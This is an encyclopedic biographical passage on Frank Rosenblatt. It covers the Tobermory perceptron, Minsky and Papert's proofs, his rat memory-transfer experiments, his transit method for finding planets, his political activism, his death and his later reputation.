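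Rosenblatt proved by example that some randomness was necessary. If two A-units start with identical connections, a fixed rule that uses only local information will always change them in the same way, so they can never take on different roles. He also proved that the procedure, with chance included and the weights to the R-units limited in size, finds a solution with probability 1 if there is one.

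In Carl Kesler's simulations, perceptrons had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Letting the first layer learn helped small perceptrons whose A-units had 50 connections each, but made little difference when the A-units had only four. Learning got worse if the first layer changed too fast.

The method that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made popular in 1986 uses gradient descent. It calculates how much a small change in each weight would alter the total error, then moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The method uses units whose output varies smoothly, because the calculation would not show how to adjust the weights of a threshold unit, which jumps from off to on.

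Nagy finds no sign that Rosenblatt considered gradient descent. But Rosenblatt identified the right problem, gave it the name still used, and sent errors backwards through the same connections that carry signals forwards. He lacked the mathematics that made this efficient in large networks.

### Tobermory and the move to simulation

Rosenblatt's group in Ithaca built a larger machine between 1961 and 1967, this time for speech. They named it Tobermory after the talking cat in a story by Saki. George Nagy, then Rosenblatt's doctoral student, worked on the electronics and described them in *System and Circuit Designs for the Tobermory Perceptron* (Nagy, 1963).

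Sound entering Tobermory first passed through 45 filters, each tuned to a different band of pitch. Forty circuits then compared the strengths of selected pairs of bands. Because the circuits measured ratios, the speaker's loudness made little difference. The comparisons produced 80 on-off signals, and each signal travelled down a chain of 20 delay units, so the machine held a record of up to two seconds of sound in 1,600 bits. These bits fed 1,000 A-units, each with a separate weight for each of 12 R-units, giving 12,000 adjustable weights, compared with 512 in the Mark I. Tobermory stored its weights in magnetic cores, which had no moving parts.

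Tobermory had four layers, but only the last set of connections could learn. In his report, Nagy proposed experiments on words, music, regional accents and speaker identification.

By the time the machine was complete, general-purpose computers could simulate perceptrons faster than special hardware could run them. Rosenblatt had already written in his book that physical models then offered little that mathematics and simulation could not, because a program can test a whole sample of random networks instead of just one. He expected hardware to become more important as the models grew, since it could receive real sights and sounds without laborious programming. Nagy later concluded that most of the Navy's money went into building machines, while most of the significant results came from simulations.

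### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Both had followed the subject for years. In his own book, Rosenblatt recommended an article by Minsky as an entertaining statement of the views of "the loyal opposition", and said that Papert's alternative proof of the convergence theorem contained several logical errors. Though critical of the perceptron, Minsky and Papert described it in their earlier paper *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* as perhaps the simplest parallel machine worth studying, and noted that the large literature on it had not addressed which geometric properties it could recognise.

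They answered that question in their book for perceptrons whose A-units each receive input from only part of the retina. If each A-unit receives input from only a small patch, the perceptron cannot determine whether a figure is all in one piece, the result that the University of Washington's *History of Neural Networks Research* singles out from the book. A figure made of three long parallel bars shows why. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar, so the figure is in one piece only if the two links join the middle bar to different neighbours. No A-unit receives input from both ends, so the total signal is a fixed amount plus a contribution from each end. The four possible figures therefore lead to the same contradictory inequalities as exclusive-or.

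In another version, an A-unit may take input from points anywhere on the retina, but only from a limited number of them. Minsky and Papert proved that to tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even, at least one A-unit must take input from every point. With two points, this task is exclusive-or, and the extra A-unit described above does take input from both. For connectedness, the number of points an A-unit must take input from grows without limit as the retina gets larger. The Mark I's A-units each took input from at most 30 of the 400 points, so no setting of its weights could have solved the odd-even problem for the whole retina.

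Minsky and Papert also showed that a solution may exist but be impractical. If the A-units respond to combinations of lit points, as in the exclusive-or example, the largest weight in the odd-even problem doubles with each added point. It is 2 for two points, 4 for three, and more than 500,000 for twenty.

All of this is consistent with Rosenblatt's theorems. Theorem 1 allows any number of A-units, each connected to the whole retina, and Theorem 4 applies only if a solution exists. Minsky and Papert showed that under realistic limits there is often no solution, or only one that requires very large resources. Rosenblatt had conceded part of this in 1962, when he wrote that a large enough perceptron could be taught to imitate any digital computer, but would learn only the answers and not the logic, and would probably fail on any program left out of its training.

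Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected the extension to networks with more layers to be "sterile". They had not proved this, and described it as an intuitive judgement that others should test, but it was the book's most influential statement about such networks. Networks with several trained layers later proved them wrong.

### Did the book end the funding?

A common account holds that *Perceptrons* cut off funding for neural networks for more than a decade. The best evidence for this is Minsky and Papert's intent. Papert acknowledged in 1988 that there had been some hostility behind the book, and that he and Minsky had thought money and effort were being wasted on perceptrons. Their standing also gave the book influence. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) draws on the idea that after a scientific controversy closes, the losing side finds it increasingly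 hard to make its views seem plausible. That would help explain why few people challenged the remark about sterility.

The timing counts against the view that Minsky and Papert's book caused the decline of neural network research. The CIA's photo-interpretation programme ended in 1966, Rosenblatt took a post in neurobiology the same year, and Tobermory had no successor. This all happened before the book came out, although its main results were circulating by 1967. In Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, Nils Nilsson, who worked on the early robot Shakey, said that neural networks lost favour in the 1960s mainly because nobody could work out how to train several layers, and that Minsky had written about only a special category of perceptrons. The book probably did more to keep new researchers and money away in the 1970s than to drive out those already in the field.

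## Memory experiments, planet detection, death and honours

### From network models to rats

From about 1963 Rosenblatt worked increasingly on how a brain could store a lifetime of experience. His earlier perceptrons sorted patterns into classes, but people also remember events in order, often after living through them only once. To account for this, he proposed the C-system, a type of network that stored sequences of patterns and could later replay them.

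In March 1971 he reviewed this work in Cornell University's *Final Summary Report on Contract Nonr 401-40*. He wrote that the C-system was probably his programme's most important theoretical contribution, and that randomly organised networks could match the human brain's memory capacity for sequences. His argument for this was mathematical. His group also simulated C-systems, but never convincingly demonstrated lifelong memory.

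The theory also did not explain what physically changes in a brain when it learns, and the "value" of Rosenblatt's 1958 units still had no known counterpart in a nerve cell. In the early 1960s the psychologist James McConnell reported that untrained flatworms picked up a learned response by eating trained ones, and in 1965 several laboratories reported similar results in rats injected with brain extracts. If learned behaviour could pass from one animal to another, chemists might be able to isolate the substance that carried it. Rosenblatt began his own experiments at about the time he joined Cornell's neurobiologists.

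His own theory gave him a reason to be sceptical. Randomly wired brains would store the same habit in different cells, so an extract from one brain should not transfer the habit to another unless the chemical acts on some type of cell that all rats share.

### A transfer experiment step by step

Rosenblatt and his colleagues published several papers on transfer in 1966. In one, Rosenblatt, John Farrow and a third colleague reported that the effect was specific to the task, meaning that recipients changed in the particular behaviour the donors had learned. They tested the recipients without giving them food, but unrewarded rats gradually stop responding.

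With Rodman Miller, Rosenblatt then compared several designs, including mazes and boxes with a left and a right door. In a Y-maze, for example, donors learned to turn into one arm for food, and the experimenters recorded which arm the recipients chose. The design they settled on used a box with two levers. Rosenblatt (1967), in *Studies of Memory Transfer in Rats*, set out the full procedure:

1. One group of donor rats learns to press the left lever for food and another group learns to press the right one. Training takes 15 minutes a day for ten days.
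2. The experimenters kill the donors and make one extract from the pooled brains of the left-trained rats and another from those of the right-trained rats.
3. Untrained recipients spend five days learning to press a single lever. On the sixth day they have two short sessions with two levers, either of which delivers food, to show which side each rat already prefers.
4. The experimenters assign the recipients to groups at random and inject each with one of the extracts, in a dose equal to half a donor brain, one brain or two.
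5. Over the next three days each recipient has six five-minute tests with both levers. Either lever still delivers food, so the rats keep pressing but have no reason to favour one side.

The result is the average percentage of left presses among rats given extract from left-trained donors, minus the average for rats given extract from right-trained donors. If the averages were 60% and 45%, the result would be +15 points. Each group is the control for the other, so anything that an injection of brain matter does to rats in general, such as making them sluggish or excitable, should affect both groups equally and cancel out.

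Preparing an extract took 11 to 14 days. Rosenblatt's team ground up the brains in batches of thirty, extracted them with water, and separated the result into fractions by adding more and more acetone. The last two fractions seemed the most active. One of them was also dangerous, so the team had to inject it very slowly and be ready to give the rat artificial respiration.

### What he found

Rosenblatt reported statistically significant effects at doses from an eightieth of a brain to four brains, but the effects varied in direction. Some recipients preferred the side their donors had learned, and others preferred the opposite side.

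The clearest pattern was a reversal of the donors' training. In results accumulated from several hundred rats, about 88% of the active recipients given less than one brain's worth of extract from left-trained rats went to the right. Most active recipients given similar doses from right-trained rats went to the left. The reversal was weaker or gave way to ordinary transfer in less active rats, and it tended to disappear at higher doses. Hunger also affected the results. Rosenblatt suggested that the extract contained several chemicals with different effects.

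That is possible, but it made the hypothesis very hard to disprove. If an experimenter tests three doses on active and inactive rats separately, and counts a shift in either direction as a success, there are six comparisons. Even if the extract does nothing, the chance that at least one is significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The 88% figure is too large to dismiss so easily, but Rosenblatt presented it as a pattern found in pooled data, not as a prediction made beforehand.

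The rats' habits added a lot of noise. A rat's preference in the second pretest correlated strongly with its choices after the injection, typically at 0.6 to 0.8, so a few rats with strong preferences could skew a small group's results. Rosenblatt conceded that the procedure was still crude and needed large numbers of animals. A pilot study by Miller with a few cats in a Y-maze found only a slight, inconclusive reversal.

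Rosenblatt replaced loose early tests of transfer through brain extracts with a much stricter one, under which the effect became small, variable and sometimes reversed. Biographical accounts usually credit him with showing that the large effects first reported were wrong and that any real transfer was at most very small, but he drew a weaker conclusion in his reports to the Navy. In 1967 he still described significant effects and planned to purify the extract with a new grant from the National Institutes of Health. In 1971 he still listed "demonstrations of behavioral effects of brain extracts" among his programme's contributions.

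### How the dispute ended

Twenty-three researchers from several laboratories reported in *Science* in 1966 that they had tried and failed to reproduce the transfer effect in rats. The best-known later claim came from Georges Ungar in Houston, who trained rats to avoid the dark and injected extracts of their brains into mice. In 1972 he announced that he had isolated the active substance, a chain of 15 amino acids that he named scotophobin, but other chemists disputed the analysis. Ungar died in 1977, and research on memory transfer ended soon afterwards. Most researchers had stopped believing that anyone could produce the effect reliably, although no single experiment had refuted it.

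*RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization* (2018) revived the idea with a different animal. Bédécarrats and colleagues gave sea slugs electric shocks to the tail over two days, which made them withdraw a body part for longer when touched. They then injected RNA from these slugs into untrained ones, which also withdrew for longer than slugs given RNA from unshocked donors. The 2019 review *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* ranks this as the strongest challenge yet to the standard view that memories are stored in the connections between nerve cells.

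The slug result gives little support to Rosenblatt's rat experiments. The slugs became more sensitive in general, which a chemical could plausibly cause by acting on many cells at once. Rosenblatt was looking for the transfer of a choice between left and right, which is far more specific.

### Finding planets by starlight

Rosenblatt's other late project was in astronomy. In 1971 he published a paper in the planetary science journal *Icarus* on how to detect planets around other stars, before anyone had found one. If a planet's orbit is edge-on to the Earth, the planet crosses in front of its star, or transits, once per orbit and blocks a little of the light. The fraction it blocks is roughly the square of the ratio of the two diameters. A planet one tenth as wide as its star, like Jupiter and the Sun, blocks (1/10)², or 1%. The Earth would block only about 0.008% of the Sun's light. The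 depth of the dip in light gives the planet's size, and the time between dips gives its orbital period.

The basic idea predated Rosenblatt's work. According to *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018), the science writer Dionysius Lardner mentioned in 1853 that some stars might fade periodically because planets pass in front of them. In 1952 the astronomer Otto Struve proposed looking for such eclipses and estimated that they would dim a star by about 2%.

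Rosenblatt's refinement was to measure the light in two colours. A star's disc looks dimmer towards its edge, an effect called limb darkening, and it dims more in blue light than in red. A planet near the edge therefore blocks relatively more red light and makes the star look slightly bluer, then blocks relatively more blue light as it reaches the middle, making the star look slightly redder.

Some illustrative figures for a planet one tenth as wide as its star show how small the change is:

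| Position of planet | Blue light blocked | Red light blocked | Change in blue-to-red ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the edge | 0.82% | 0.90% | +0.08% |
| At the centre | 1.36% | 1.20% | −0.16% |

The colour signal is several times weaker than the dip. But *Extra-Solar Planets*, a later review, explains that the method relies on the ratio between the two colours rather than on absolute brightness. If haze or a drifting instrument dims both colours equally, the ratio stays the same. The sequence of bluer, redder and bluer again would also help to distinguish a planet from a flickering star.

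### The link to Kepler

There is good evidence that Rosenblatt's paper influenced NASA's Kepler space telescope, which launched in 2009 and found more than 2,600 planets. William Borucki, who led the mission, told Grant in the magazine interview *Planet Hunter* that he had come across this "brilliant paper" while reading the literature. He and the astronomer Audrey Summers corrected parts of it and used it to work out what instrument the search would need. In the interview, Borucki misremembered Rosenblatt as a neurosurgeon who had drowned while canoeing, so he evidently knew him only through the paper.

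According to Borucki's *Brief History of the Kepler Mission* (2010), one correction was to the probability of detecting a planet. In their 1984 paper, Borucki and Summers concluded that ground-based astronomers would have to watch at least 13,000 stars at once to find Jupiter-sized planets, and that finding Earth-sized planets would require a space telescope.

They needed so many stars because transits are rare. A planet in an orbit like Jupiter's has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of crossing its star as seen from Earth, and it would do so only once every twelve years. Even if every star had such a planet, 13,000 stars would produce only about one transit a year.

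In his slides *Brief History of Transit Photometry*, Borucki credited Rosenblatt with the first thorough discussion of what a transit search requires. That seems a fair description of Kepler's debt to him, since the mission did not use his two-colour technique. Kepler measured total brightness in one broad band, and in space it had no atmosphere to correct for.

Rosenblatt also built an observatory behind his house near Ithaca and took part in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. His programme designed a technique for detecting weak laser signals against a bright background.

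### Were the late projects failures?

Dobson and Mosteirin write that by 1971 Rosenblatt's peers thought almost all his varied projects had come to nothing, and they count the rat experiments and the search for extraterrestrials among his very public failures. They add that Cornell did not support his astronomy, although colleagues including the astronomer Carl Sagan did. Nagy gives a kinder account, though he was a former student speaking at a symposium in Rosenblatt's honour. He describes the rat work neutrally, as an attempt to find the biochemical basis of learning, and points out that NASA now pursues the planet-detection method.

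The biographers are right about memory transfer, and they also condemn the experiments as unethical. They offer less evidence that colleagues had dismissed Rosenblatt. They quote doubts from Richard O'Brien, the head of Cornell's biologists, who said at Rosenblatt's memorial that nobody yet knew whether the perceptron research had been on the right track. But Cornell had made Rosenblatt acting co-chairman of his section. His Navy funding had shrunk, partly because Congress had barred the military from paying for research without a direct military purpose.

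Some of the programme's other late work held up better. According to Cornell University's report, Tobermory learned to tell apart pairs of spoken syllables and worked reasonably well with new voices. Albert Buerger, a doctoral student, showed that the hippocampus is involved in cats' memory.

### Politics and students

In December 1967 Rosenblatt wrote a statement endorsing Eugene McCarthy, the Minnesota senator who was challenging President Lyndon Johnson over the Vietnam War, and circulated it among Cornell's faculty for signatures. In 1968 he put aside his research and teaching for three months to work on McCarthy's primary campaigns in New Hampshire and California. He also lent the campaign $1,000 to print a booklet and went to the Democratic convention in Chicago.

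In 1970 he joined about twenty Cornell students and academics, including Sagan, in the Air War Study Group, which studied American bombing in Indochina. He told university reporters that the group would also lobby for a Senate amendment to withdraw American troops from Vietnam by the end of 1971. The amendment failed in September 1970. *The Air War in Indochina*, the group's report, called automated warfare a step backward and was dedicated to his memory.

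Dobson and Mosteirin connect this activism with Rosenblatt's growing unease about the military uses of his inventions. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that he left few personal writings and that his view of his own responsibility is unclear. In 1967 he argued that Cornell should give up its Buffalo laboratory, where he had developed the perceptron. He said people there had long thought they would be better off without Cornell, and he did not mention the war.

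Rosenblatt chaired a faculty committee on minority groups at Cornell. In its report he wrote that the university had a "moral obligation" to help people deprived of an education by race, poverty or social circumstances, including by making it possible for them to stay once they had enrolled. He welcomed undergraduates into his laboratory, and colleagues remembered that he had helped many students adjust to university life.

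### Death and tributes

Rosenblatt died on 11 July 1971, his 43rd birthday, while sailing on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. He had recently bought a 41-foot wooden sailing boat, the *Shearwater*, and had learned to sail largely from books. He and two young companions were crossing from Oxford, on the eastern shore, to Annapolis. One of them, William Mutch, later told the biographers that the wind shifted and the sail swung across the boat. Rosenblatt became tangled in the ropes that controlled it and went overboard. His companions pulled him back on deck but could not revive him, and radio problems delayed the Coast Guard.

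Cornell held a memorial on 16 July. McCarthy, who had left the Senate that January, spoke there and called Rosenblatt "a kind of universal brother". On 28 July Hugh Carey, a congressman from New York, paid tribute to him in the House of Representatives and entered the memorial speeches in the *Congressional Record*, along with Rosenblatt's poem "Courage". Carey also offered condolences to Rosenblatt's brother Maurice, a well-connected Washington lobbyist. The Library of Congress keeps Rosenblatt's few surviving papers in Maurice's collection.

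### His later reputation

Pamela McCorduck gave Rosenblatt about two pages in *Machines Who Think* (1979), one of the first histories of artificial intelligence. She quoted an unnamed scientist who called him "a press agent's dream". She also wrote that the computer scientist Leon Harmon was still angry at finding a perceptron in the Smithsonian Institution beside John von Neumann's computer, as if the two were equally important. Dobson and Mosteirin argue that she adopted the attitudes of her main sources, who worked on symbolic AI, the rival approach based on explicit rules. But McCorduck also reported that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute still spoke of Rosenblatt with respect and affection.

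Opinion of Rosenblatt's research changed when networks with several trained layers began to work in the 1980s, and changed further when they came to dominate the field after 2012. Nagy counted more than 2,800 citations of the 1958 *Psychological Review* article by 2011. The Mark I is still in the Smithsonian's collection.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) created the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2004 to honour outstanding contributions to computing methods inspired by biology or language, including neural networks. The first recipient was Lawrence Fogel, a pioneer of evolutionary computation, in 2006, though some summaries date the first award to 2004. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton received the 2026 award for their work on reinforcement learning, and the latest recipient named is Shun-ichi Amari, for 2027.

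Some writers now call Rosenblatt the father of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Charles Tappert, who wrote his doctoral thesis in Rosenblatt's programme, argued in 2019 that Rosenblatt had explored all the basic ingredients of today's systems. Tappert was willing for him to share the title with Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for making deep networks practical. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa also have a claim, having published a working method for training networks layer by layer in Soviet Ukraine in 1965, as does Amari, who described training a multilayer network by gradient descent in 1967. Rosenblatt has the strongest claim if the title recognises the first in-depth study of layered learning networks, but a weaker one if it recognises the discovery of an efficient way to train them.

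Dobson and Mosteirin's 2025 biography is the fullest attempt so far to restore Rosenblatt's reputation. It draws on his papers and interviews with people who knew him, and includes poems made from old texts about the perceptron. Dobson and Mosteirin conclude that modern AI has vindicated his approach, but they exaggerate when they describe today's language models as essentially the technology he developed in the 1950s. Those models depend on training methods and a network design that he did not have.
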